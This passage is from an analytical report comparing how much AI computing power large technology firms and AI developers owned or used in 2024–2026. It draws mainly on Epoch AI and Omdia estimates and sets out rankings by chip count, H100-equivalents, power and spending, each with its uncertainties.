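|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.67M | 0.58M |
| H100e | 669,000 | 612,000 |
| Total TDP | 591 MW | 412 MW |
| Spending | $9.7B | $13.3B |

Google leads in number of chips and probably in power. For Microsoft to match Google in power, each of its 200,000 Maia chips would have to draw about 900 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. Microsoft leads in spending because a Hopper costs about $25,000 in the table, while the average TPU made in 2024 cost Google about $3,600. Even with Epoch AI's higher TPU count, Google's spending would reach only $12.2 billion.

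ByteDance and Tencent remain far behind all four US firms. ByteDance also bought about 20,000 chips from Cambricon in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but these add only about 5,000 H100e. Omdia's published figures don't include the buyers of Huawei's chips. If ByteDance had bought every Ascend that Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold that year, its total would be about 220,000 H100e, less than half of Amazon's 590,000.

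### Did Meta have 1.5 million of its own chips?

Omdia's figure for Meta is the least reliable of these counts. In March 2026, more than a year after the period Omdia covered, Meta (2026) said that it used "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips for inference on posts and advertisements, and *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (Meta, 2026) repeats the phrase. Omdia's figure is hard to reconcile with that disclosure. Meta was promoting the programme, so it had little reason to say "hundreds of thousands" if the number was above a million.

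The first MTIA could not have accounted for many of them. Joshi writes in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* that Meta planned a full-scale rollout in 2022 but decided against using the chip widely. The chip is rated at 102 trillion 8-bit operations per second, only 5% of an H100's rating. If a large share of the 1.5 million had been first-generation chips, Meta's total in H100e would be lower than the 721,000 given above.

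Meta's spending also makes Omdia's figure of 1.5 million MTIA chips hard to believe. If all of the $987 million that Meta paid Broadcom in 2024 had gone on that many chips, each would have cost about $660, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated price for a TPU v5e. With 500,000 chips, the price would have been a more ordinary one of nearly $2,000. Omdia's figure is still possible, because the MTIA is smaller and simpler than most AI chips and Meta could have bought some of them in earlier years.

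If "hundreds of thousands" of MTIAs means between 200,000 and just under a million, Meta had between 0.6 and 1.4 million AI chips of all kinds. It would fall from first to third, behind Google and Amazon, or to fourth if it had fewer than 384,000 MTIAs. Its computing power would fall from 721,000 H100e to between 488,000 and 631,000.

Sources also disagree about Amazon's count. Omdia's figure of 1.3 million implies about a million older chips, but Epoch AI infers only about 200,000 from a SemiAnalysis chart. With the lower number, Amazon would have 0.70 million chips in total, fewer than Microsoft's 0.78 million. The next table shows how far these alternative counts move each firm, using Epoch AI's TPU count as the upper figure for Google.

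| Firm | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.67M–2.36M | 669,000–897,000 |
| Microsoft | 0.78M | 612,000–812,000 |
| Amazon | 0.70M–1.50M | 437,000–590,000 |
| Meta | 0.60M–1.40M | 488,000–631,000 |

Google has the most chips throughout these ranges, but Microsoft could rank anywhere from second to fourth, so the claim that Microsoft had the fewest chips of the four is weak, even though it follows directly from Omdia's figures.

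The ranking by H100e is less sensitive to these errors, because the chips with the most uncertain counts are slow. Removing 800,000 of Amazon's older chips cuts its number of chips by more than half but its computing power by only about a quarter. Google and Microsoft hold the top two places by H100e in almost every combination. Meta could pass Microsoft only if Meta had nearly a million MTIAs and Microsoft's Maias added almost nothing.

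Errors in Meta's chip count will matter more as its chips become faster. Meta began using the MTIA 300 to train recommendation models, and by March 2026 it had finished laboratory tests of the MTIA 400, which is five times as fast at 8-bit operations. It plans to deploy two more models, the 450 and 500, on a mass scale in 2027. Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in speed from the 300 to the 500, but that compares 8-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one, so the increase in H100e would be smaller. Epoch AI's more recent ownership estimates, in which Google had the most computing power at the end of 2025, exclude both MTIA and Maia.

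## Ownership and spending: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Omdia's counts cover a single year. Epoch AI estimates all the AI computing power the large firms own by dividing the totals in its sales table among buyers. By its estimate, Google owned far more than any other company at the end of 2025. But Google had probably spent less on chips than Microsoft, and its capital expenditure that year was lower than Microsoft's or Amazon's.

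### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Ownership is easiest to assign for in-house chips. Epoch AI credits all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon, because it knows of no completed sales to outside customers by then.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because Nvidia rarely names its buyers and many of its chips pass through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. But Nvidia does report how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most of 2025, about 50% came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter ending in January 2026, slightly over 50% came from "hyperscalers", its five largest customers. That group includes Meta, so the other four's combined share must have fallen.

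Epoch AI splits the group's total between firms by averaging the Bloomberg and Omdia estimates. By this method, Microsoft accounts for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.5%, and Amazon and Google for 7% each. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that the four firms bought only these products from Nvidia. Dividing each firm's share by 0.88 gives its share of data-centre revenue, which is 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

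Analysts have published little on the 2025 shares, so Epoch AI adjusted the older ones to fit Nvidia's statements. The older shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%. If the four together supplied 50%, Oracle's share would be 13%, which is too much for a firm with half of Meta's capital spending. Epoch AI therefore gave Oracle 7 to 8% and raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each.

It also used capex to check the shares of Microsoft and Meta, which depend mainly on Nvidia. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of its capex in 2025 than in 2024, which is unlikely because AI was driving the increase in capex that year. A share of about 13% removes that decline. A rough model that estimates Nvidia purchases from capex gives 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Any of these shares could therefore easily be off by two or three percentage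 points.

The last step converts shares of revenue into numbers of chips. Epoch AI excludes the models that Nvidia made for China and assumes that every large US buyer gets the same mix of the remaining models. It also allows for a discount to hyperscalers. If they make up half the market (*h* = 0.5) and pay 5 to 10% less than other customers (*d* = 0.05 to 0.10), each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies, or 3 to 6% more.

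This assumption means that any reversal between large US firms in these data must come from TPUs, Trainium or AMD chips, because firms with the same mix of chips rank the same way in every unit. If one firm received its Blackwell chips much earlier than another, the estimates would not show it.

For AMD, Epoch AI extends Omdia's 2024 figures, in which Meta has about half of all MI300X chips and Microsoft has 30%. Epoch AI has little evidence for 2025, and its interval for Meta's share runs from 30% to 60%.

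### The ranking at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four firms. The table shows these figures beside capex for 2025 (for Oracle, the four quarters to November).

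| Firm | Computing power owned, end of 2025 | Capex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5M H100e | about $90B |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5M H100e | about $110B |
| Amazon | about 2.5M H100e | more than $110B |
| Meta | 2.25M H100e | $72B |
| Oracle | just over 1M H100e | about $35B |

Google's first place looks safe. Its TPUs account for almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and Nvidia chips add roughly 1.2 million. Even at the low end of the TPU interval, Google would have about 4.3 million, well above the estimate for Microsoft. Installation delays don't change the order either. Assuming chips take a quarter to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of the year, which is still more than Microsoft had bought.

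An older estimate gives some support to the TPU figures. In 2024 Epoch AI used a SemiAnalysis report that Google had TPUs in data centres drawing over 1 gigawatt. Assuming the whole fleet was as efficient as the TPU v4, it estimated the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. The current sales table gives a total of 652,000 H100e for TPUs up to September 2024. Neither method is precise enough to expect so close a match, because the table omits TPUs made before late 2022 and the power figure was only a lower limit.

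Amazon and Meta are much closer together. One percentage point of Nvidia's sales outside China is worth about 110,000 H100e in the sales table, so moving just over one point from Amazon to Meta would erase Amazon's lead. Meta's own chips, which the estimate leaves out, could add up to about 180,000 H100e at the speed assumed in the previous section. (Network World attributes about half of Amazon's computing power to AMD, but Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon and credits that half to Nvidia.)

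Oracle's fifth place is also less certain than it looks, because Omdia is the only analyst firm that has published a figure for Oracle's purchases. The next firm down is probably CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and reports a lot about its own capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave has 852,000 H100e, with an interval of only 811,000 to 866,000.

On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its world total, which had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had added about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gave the five firms' combined share as "about two-thirds" in its newsletter and as 71% in a later analysis, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The correction probably explains the difference, because the firms' holdings of about 14.3 million H100e are 68% of the earlier total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million. The correction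 did not change the order of the five firms.

### Why capital expenditure gives a different order

Amazon ranks first by capex and third by computing power, while Google ranks third by capex and first by computing power. Some of this difference could arise because capex covers one year, while the ownership estimates cover everything bought since 2022. For a fairer comparison, the next table uses the sales table to add up only the chips sold in 2025, with Epoch AI's shares for that year. The sales data run to about the end of October for Nvidia chips and TPUs, to September for AMD chips and to December for Amazon's own chips.

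| Firm | Nvidia share, 2025 | H100e bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9% | 2.8M |
| Microsoft | 21% | 1.5M |
| Amazon | 9% | 1.3M |
| Meta | 13% | 1.1M |
| Oracle | 7.5% | 0.5M |

The companies rank in the same order by H100-equivalents bought as by total holdings, so the difference between stock and flow does not explain the reversal. Microsoft's capital expenditure per H100-equivalent bought was about twice Google's.

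Amazon's capital expenditure (capex) is a poor guide to its AI computing power, mainly because of its retail business. Epoch AI says that a large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of the four companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, publishes a capex figure for AI alone.

Leasing distorts the comparison in the other direction, because capex understates the equipment purchases of a firm that leases its data centres relative to one that builds them. A firm that builds its own records the land, concrete and power systems as capex. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, because it leases its sites and starts paying for them only on delivery. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which would suggest that it accounted for 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI estimated 7 to 8% to allow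 for the leasing.

Joint ownership and renting also make it harder to assign chips to companies. According to Epoch AI, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the company that controls them. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its customers. The owners of those chips made the investment, but Microsoft decides who uses them.

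Chips are also a small part of what some firms spend. Google paid Broadcom about $12 to 13 billion for TPUs in 2025, roughly 14% of its capex, and the buildings, servers and networks around them probably cost several times as much. Google's capex exceeded Meta's by about $18 billion, probably less than Google spent on TPU data centres. The accounts are therefore consistent with the analysts' view that Google buys fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, but they don't show how many fewer.

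Press reports of project costs have similar problems. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a campus in Abilene, Texas. At under $50,000 per chip, including the rest of the server rack, the order should have cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI suspects that the larger figure covered a later expansion or included equipment other than computers.

Companies pay for buildings before they install chips, so capex can also rise before computing power does. 财联社's *谷歌，盘后暴跌* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. That is more than half of its 2025 total, and the company expects to spend $195 to 205 billion in 2026. Part of this money will pay for sites that hold no chips until 2027 or later.

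### Google and Microsoft in four units

Spending on chips alone excludes the cost of warehouses and buildings. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's sales table. Nvidia sold 7.74 million chips outside China up to October 2025, totalling 11.0 million H100e, 6.61 gigawatts of TDP and $218 billion. Microsoft gets 21% of each total, and Google gets 8% plus all the TPUs. The last column adds 30% of AMD's MI300X and later chips to Microsoft's total but excludes the MI300A, which went mainly to scientific computing.

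| Unit | Google: TPUs | Google: Nvidia | Google: total | Microsoft: Nvidia | Microsoft: with AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.66M | 0.62M | 6.28M | 1.63M | 1.82M |
| H100e | 3.10M | 0.88M | 3.98M | 2.31M | 2.58M |
| Total TDP | 1.92 GW | 0.53 GW | 2.45 GW | 1.39 GW | 1.54 GW |
| Spending | $21.5B | $17.4B | $38.9B | $45.8B | $48.4B |

If we count only Microsoft's Nvidia chips, Google has 3.9 times as many chips as Microsoft, 1.7 times as much computing power in H100e and 1.8 times as much power capacity. Including Microsoft's AMD chips lowers these ratios to 3.5, 1.5 and 1.6. Microsoft leads in spending, by 18% without AMD and 24% with it.

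The totals are lower than Epoch AI's end-of-year figures mainly because they stop about two months earlier, during a period of fast growth. The ratio between the two firms is similar, at about 1.5 to 1 in H100e.

The Nvidia shares are the weakest numbers in this calculation, so it helps to ask how wrong they would have to be. For Microsoft to draw level with Google, its share of Nvidia's sales would have to exceed Google's by the following amounts, with AMD included:

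| Unit | Gap in Nvidia share at which the two firms are level |
|---|---|
| Chips | 71 percentage points |
| H100e | 26 percentage points |
| Total TDP | 27 percentage points |
| Spending | 9 percentage points |

The estimated gap is 13 points (21% minus 8%). Google clearly leads in number of chips, because no plausible pair of shares gives a gap close to 71 points.

Google's lead in H100e is also robust. Epoch AI thinks reports of large orders, including one for 400,000 Blackwell chips, mostly rule out a Google share of 5% or less. Even if Google's share was 5% and Microsoft's was 25%, Google would lead by 3.65 million H100e to 3.02 million. The two would be level only if TPUs also provided a fifth less computing power than estimated, which is about the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Microsoft's Maia chips would not close the gap in the central estimates either, since even 200,000 of them,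 each matching an H100, would add only 0.2 million H100e.

Microsoft's lead in spending is much weaker. With 18% for Microsoft, as in the capex model, and 9% for Google, as in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, the two would have spent nearly the same amount, $41.9 billion for Microsoft and $41.1 billion for Google. Without AMD, Google would be ahead. Microsoft probably does rank first in spending, but it is safer to conclude that Google's large lead in computing power disappears when the unit is money.

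### What the price of a TPU measures

A TPU v6e costs Google about a sixth as much as an H100, which is rated only slightly faster. In the 2025 sales data, Google spent about $10.3 billion on TPUs and, with a 9% share, about $9.9 billion on Nvidia chips. The TPUs provided 2.2 million H100e and the Nvidia chips 0.6 million, so a dollar spent on TPUs bought 3.5 times as much rated computing power.

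Most of that gap comes from the sellers' margins. Epoch AI estimates what the chips cost to manufacture, which allows a comparison before anyone takes a profit:

| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Price to buyer | Cost per H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $1,900 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $11,700 | $2,200 | $5,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $5,700–7,300 | $37,000 | $2,500 | $14,600 |

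Per H100e, the B200 costs about a third more than the v6e to manufacture but more than three times as much to buy. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75% across the company and may be higher on the B200, compared with roughly 60% for Broadcom on TPUs. The B200's price also includes some server parts, so the table somewhat overstates the profit on the chip itself.

Part of the margin that buyers pay Nvidia covers the design of the chip and its software. Google designs the TPU's architecture with its own engineers, and the $4,100 doesn't include that cost. The full cost of a TPU to Google is therefore higher, though the design cost is spread over millions of chips.

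One way to correct for this is to value TPUs at Nvidia's prices. Outside China, Nvidia's customers paid an average of $19,800 per H100e. At that rate, Google's TPUs would be worth $61.5 billion instead of $21.5 billion, and its total would rise to $78.9 billion, compared with Microsoft's $48.4 billion. This is not independent evidence that Google is ahead, because pricing every chip at the same amount per H100e reproduces the H100e ranking in dollars. Excluding AMD chips, Google's lead over Microsoft is 1.7 to 1 in both H100e and dollars.

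For Google to match Microsoft in spending, the TPU price would have to rise by 32% if Microsoft's AMD chips are excluded and 44% if they are included, which would still leave TPUs at half of Nvidia's average price per H100e. Microsoft's lead in spending depends on valuing TPUs at the price inside Google's supply chain. Any reasonable estimate of what an outside buyer would pay for them puts Google ahead.

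### The same reversal between Amazon and Meta

Amazon also makes many of its own chips cheaply, while Meta buys most of its computing power from Nvidia and AMD. The table extends the calculation to both companies, using 8% of Nvidia's sales for Amazon, and 11% of those sales plus half of the same AMD chips for Meta.

| Firm | Chips | H100e | Total TDP | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.28M | 3.98M | 2.45 GW | $38.9B |
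| Amazon | 3.02M | 2.02M | 1.23 GW | $23.0B |
| Microsoft | 1.82M | 2.58M | 1.54 GW | $48.4B |
| Meta | 1.17M | 1.66M | 0.98 GW | $28.3B |

Amazon leads Meta in every unit except spending, where it ranks last. The $4,000 price of a Trainium2 is even less comparable with Nvidia's prices than a TPU's price is. Amazon owns the chip's designer, Annapurna Labs, and the outside firms that help design it, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from TPUs. The spending figure also excludes Amazon's older chips, but including them would put Amazon ahead of Meta only if they cost more than $5 billion.

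Amazon's lead over Meta in H100e is only about 20%, and different assumptions could reverse it. If Amazon had 200,000 older chips rather than a million, its total would fall to about 1.86 million H100e. Meta could then pass it with a slightly larger share of Nvidia's sales or a large number of its own chips.

Microsoft and Amazon switch places for a different reason. Amazon has 1.7 times as many chips as Microsoft, but Microsoft's average chip is rated 2.1 times as high, at 1.42 H100e against 0.67. Microsoft leads in H100e, power and spending, and Amazon leads only in chip count. Under the low estimate of its older chips, Amazon would have 2.2 million chips and a modest lead in that count.

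### When outside customers buy TPUs

The assumptions that Google owns every TPU and that each should be priced at what Google paid were reasonable until the end of 2025 but began to fail in 2026. Anthropic, which had rented TPUs through Google's cloud, ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production.

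At 2.33 H100e each, those chips would total 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own them, so they would count towards the total for chips Google designed but not the total for chips it owns. If Google provided them through its cloud instead, they would count towards both totals.

Epoch AI also plans to replace the price that Google pays with an average over all TPU customers. It is unclear whether the $21 billion and the 600,000 chips are part of the same purchase. If they are, Anthropic is paying about $35,000 per TPU v7, which is three times Google's price and about as much per H100e as a B200 costs. The order may include racks and networking, in which case the price of the chip alone would be lower.

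If 15% of TPU v7s sold for $35,000 each and Google bought the rest for $11,700 each, the average price would be about $15,200. A table that applied this average to Google's own chips would overstate Google's spending on them by about 30%.

Google is also selling TPUs directly. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Google sells them as complete systems with networking, storage and software, so dividing this revenue by the number of chips sold would overstate the price per chip. 财联社 reports that Oracle will begin offering TPUs in its own cloud in 2027, the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. Who owns those TPUs will affect how Google and Oracle rank against each other.

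The quantities are large enough to affect Google's position. Anthropic has also arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, which heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* converts to 3.5 million chips at 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI allows about 1,700 watts per TPU v7, including the rest of the server equipment, which gives 2.1 million. Even the lower figure is about as many TPUs as Google received in all of 2025, though the same capacity would power fewer chips of a later generation that draws more power. Which company's total the chips count toward will depend on whether Anthropic buys or rents them.

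### The case for counting money

Spending has advantages as a unit. Companies publish capex every quarter under common accounting rules, and auditors check the annual figures, while nobody audits counts of H100e. Capex also makes long trends easy to follow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capex has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The audited spending figure includes warehouses, but chip spending by firm is an estimate that combines the uncertain shares used for the chip counts with a chip price. Epoch AI advises against using its ownership data for financial analysis.

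Estimates of spending can be more stable than estimates of computing power. The January 2026 revision that added 36% to the computing power of Google's TPUs barely changed their estimated cost. An analyst who distrusts the estimated mix of TPU models therefore has good reason to track Google over time by spending. That stability does not help in comparing Google with Microsoft, because their suppliers' prices differ by far more than 36%.

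A dollar also buys more computing power as chips improve. At the table's prices, an A100 cost about $38,000 per H100e, and a B300 costs about $17,000. A ranking by total spending since 2022 therefore counts early purchases of A100s more than twice as heavily as purchases of B300s with the same total rated speed.

The best argument for measuring computing power by spending is that prices may reflect differences between chips that H100e misses. Chips differ in memory, networking and software, and Epoch AI warns that an H100e from an AMD MI300X may be more or less useful than one from a TPU v6e or a B300, depending on the work. Customers who pay three times as much per rated operation for Nvidia chips presumably get some added benefit. Google buys Nvidia chips in large numbers, although it could have spent the money on its own TPUs.

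But Google's purchases have other explanations. Nvidia chips are the most popular among cloud customers, so Google needs them to compete for those customers. Epoch AI also cites an industry analyst who thinks that TPUs suit Google better and that Google buys Nvidia chips because it can't get enough TPUs. In that case, the high price reflects scarcity. A price also shows only the minimum a chip is worth to its buyer. Google must value a TPU v6e at $4,100 or more, but it might have been willing to pay several times that.

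Spending is most reliable for comparing firms that use the same suppliers in similar proportions, and for those firms it produces nearly the same ratios as the other units. Microsoft and Meta both depend mainly on Nvidia, with AMD second. In the table above, Microsoft leads Meta by 1.7 to 1 in spending and by about 1.6 to 1 in chips, H100e and power.

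## Data-centre power: ranking AI developers and cloud firms in megawatts

Capital expenditure is a poor guide to the computing power of developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For these developers, and for cloud firms such as CoreWeave, electrical power is often the best public evidence of size. But companies use "megawatts" for several different quantities, and a ranking that mixes them can be wrong even if every firm uses the same chips.

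### What a megawatt figure covers

Epoch AI separates four kinds of power, each including the one before it. The table applies them to an H100, using wattages from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The last row adds 30% for cooling and other overheads, which is the average across 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Together, these data centres have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

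| Kind of power | What it covers | Watts per H100 | H100s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip TDP | The AI chips alone | 700 | 1.43M |
| Server power | Also processors, storage and links inside the server | 1,275 | 0.78M |
| IT power | Also switches between servers and management computers | 1,450 | 0.69M |
| Facility power | Also cooling, lighting and electrical losses | about 1,890 | 0.53M |

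Facility power is 2.7 times TDP for an H100 and about 2.3 times for a B200, so doubling TDP underestimates it. Epoch AI multiplied TDP by 2.5 to estimate how much electricity the chips sold each quarter would need.

Cooling and electrical losses require an extra 20% to 50% on top of the IT power, depending on the site. A firm that reports 100 MW of facility power therefore has 67 to 83 MW of IT power, which is less than a firm that reports 85 MW of IT power.

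The same problem could affect the two largest independent AI developers. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for itself at the end of 2025 and, in a memo to investors, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. If OpenAI's figure for itself covered whole facilities but its figure for Anthropic covered only IT equipment, overhead above 36% would put Anthropic ahead. This mismatch is unlikely, since OpenAI produced both figures and had no obvious reason to define them differently.

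All these figures describe capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so one firm's capacity isn't comparable with another's electricity use.

### Computing power per watt

The next table shows each chip's H100e rating divided by its TDP and, where Epoch AI has an estimate, by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes that IT power for TPUs is 74% higher than TDP, as it is for Nvidia's B200 racks.

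| Chip | H100e per kilowatt of TDP | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per kilowatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.4 | – | – |
| A100 | 0.8 | 930 | 0.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.1 | – | – |
| Trainium2 | 1.3 | 870 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 1,450 | 0.7 |
| B300 | 1.8 | 2,220 | 1.1 |
| B200 | 2.1 | 2,090 | 1.2 |
| TPU v7 | 2.4 | 1,670 | 1.4 |
| TPU v6e | 2.4 | 660 | 1.4 |

Comparisons of chips' performance per watt depend on whether power is measured as TDP or as IT power, which includes the rest of the server and the network. An H100's IT power is 2.1 times its TDP, but a B200's is only 1.7 times. The B200 therefore outperforms the H100 by about 1.5 to 1 per watt of TDP and almost 1.8 to 1 per watt of IT power. Trainium2 is slightly behind the H100 per watt of TDP and slightly ahead per watt of IT power, but Amazon has not published official power figures for its servers, so the change in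 order may not be real.

A firm with newer chips gains on rivals with older ones when the unit changes from megawatts to H100-equivalents (H100e). A firm with only B200s needs 57 MW of IT power to match the computing power of a rival with 100 MW of H100s. If it has between 57 and 100 MW, it ranks behind that rival in megawatts but ahead in H100e.

OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, a factor of 9.5. Its computing power grew faster, by a factor of about 17 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), because the later additions included many Blackwell chips.

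### CoreWeave, xAI and two large sites

CoreWeave's power figure can be checked against its chip count because it published both for the same date. Its stock-market filing, as reported by NBC San Diego, listed over 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, mostly Hoppers, and 360 MW of active power at the end of 2024. That is 1,440 watts per GPU, almost exactly the IT power of an H100. The 360 MW probably excludes cooling, since including it would leave only about 1,100 watts per GPU for the computing equipment, less than an H100 server needs.

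CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives over 850 MW of active power at the end of 2025 but no chip count. Epoch AI estimates how many GPUs the company added that year from its quarterly power additions of 60, 50, 120 and 260 MW. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the lag between Nvidia booking a sale and CoreWeave installing the chips fell from one quarter early in the year to about five weeks by the end. It then divides the power assigned to each chip model by the IT power of one such chip, which gives about 247,000 new GPUs.

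| CoreWeave | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 250,000 | 497,000 | 2.0× |
| Active power | 360 MW | 850 MW | 2.4× |
| Computing power | 249,000 H100e | 781,000 H100e | 3.1× |

The total of 781,000 H100e covers only chips in operation. Epoch AI's figure of 852,000 for CoreWeave's holdings also includes chips that were waiting for power.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of only 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, which depends on CoreWeave having bought the average mix. The same 850 MW would have held about 580,000 H100e if all of CoreWeave's 2025 additions had been Hoppers, or about 845,000 if they had all been B200s. Epoch AI also checked its estimate against revenue. Its chip counts imply $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. But this check hardly tests the mix, because at the rental prices Epoch AI assumes, $2 an hour for a Hopper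 and $3 for a Blackwell, a megawatt of B200s earns only about 6% more than a megawatt of Hoppers.

The next table compares CoreWeave with xAI's two Colossus data centres, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana (used by Anthropic) and the Abilene campus in Texas (used by OpenAI). Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The power figure for Colossus and the chip count for Abilene are calculated from the wattages and ratings above.

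| Fleet or site | Date | AI chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Dec 2025 | 497,000 | 850 MW | 781,000 | 920 |
| Colossus 1 and 2 | Dec 2025 | 340,000 | 580 MW | 554,000 | 950 |
| Rainier, Indiana | Dec 2025 | 700,000 | 610 MW | 470,000 | 770 |
| Abilene | Mar 2026 | 200,000 | 590 MW | 510,000 | 860 |

CoreWeave's lead over xAI is 1.4 or 1.5 to 1 in every unit, because both firms have a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells. Even if CoreWeave had added only Hoppers in 2025, it would still be slightly ahead in H100e.

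Rainier ranks higher by number of chips, with twice as many as Colossus, but Colossus ranks higher by computing power, with 18% more. In megawatts they are too close to rank. The chip count for xAI's Colossus comes largely from company statements, while Rainier's is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI has miscounted Rainier's type of chip before. An 18% error in Rainier's total is therefore quite possible. Rainier's two-to-one lead in number of chips is much more certain.

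Abilene appears to rank above Colossus in power but below it in computing power. This isn't a real reversal, because the gap in power is under 2% and the Abilene estimate is three months later than the Colossus one. By April 2026, another 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 had raised xAI's total to about 832,000 H100e.

The Abilene figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. At 2,090 watts per chip, 590 MW of IT power would support about 280,000 B200s, or 710,000 H100e, which is 40% more than Epoch AI's estimate for the site. Perhaps the power was ready before the chips were. To check its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch AI applied Abilene's ratio of H100e to megawatts and got 734,000 H100e, within about 6% of its main estimate. But Abilene should have had a clearly higher ratio than CoreWeave, since it was built for Blackwells and at least half of CoreWeave's chips were Hoppers, so the close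 match is weaker evidence for the estimate than it appears.

SpaceX, xAI's parent, has since reported 1.0 GW of "nameplate" capacity on 31 March 2026. The chips at Colossus by about that date would need only 0.83 GW of IT power, so the 1.0 GW may well include cooling. CoreWeave probably also had about 1.0 GW at that date, if it added the 145 to 200 MW that Epoch AI projected for the quarter. The two firms would then have been level in reported power, even though CoreWeave had roughly 0.95 to 1.0 million H100e and SpaceX 0.83 million. The difference would come from what each company includes in its power figure, since SpaceX's chips were, if anything, more efficient.

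### Five AI developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI (2026) also estimates how much computing power AI developers have available for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. The estimates cover OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the new name for xAI), and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
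| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 1.9 GW | OpenAI's own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | (1.6 GW) | Google's chips and DeepMind's likely share |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 1.4 GW | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | (1.1 GW) | Meta's chips and the laboratory's likely share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | (0.6 GW) | Chips at Colossus, plus rented capacity |

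The power figures in brackets are calculated backwards from H100e, because Google and Meta don't publish the power their laboratories use and SpaceX gave no figure for the end of 2025. The documentation's estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e (interval 587,000 to 787,000), is slightly higher than the announcement's, but SpaceXAI ranks fifth on either estimate.

For the three developers with direct evidence, the order is the same in gigawatts and H100e. All five fleets provide between about 870 and 990 H100e per megawatt, a range of roughly 15%, so changing the unit could reverse the order of two developers only if their power differed by less than that. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is wider in H100e (1.46 to 1) than in gigawatts (1.36 to 1) because Trainium2, which is less efficient than Blackwell, makes up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power.

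Other assumptions affect the order far more than the unit does. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used 46% of that capacity. At 51%, DeepMind would match OpenAI. Epoch AI considers any share from 32% to 67% plausible.

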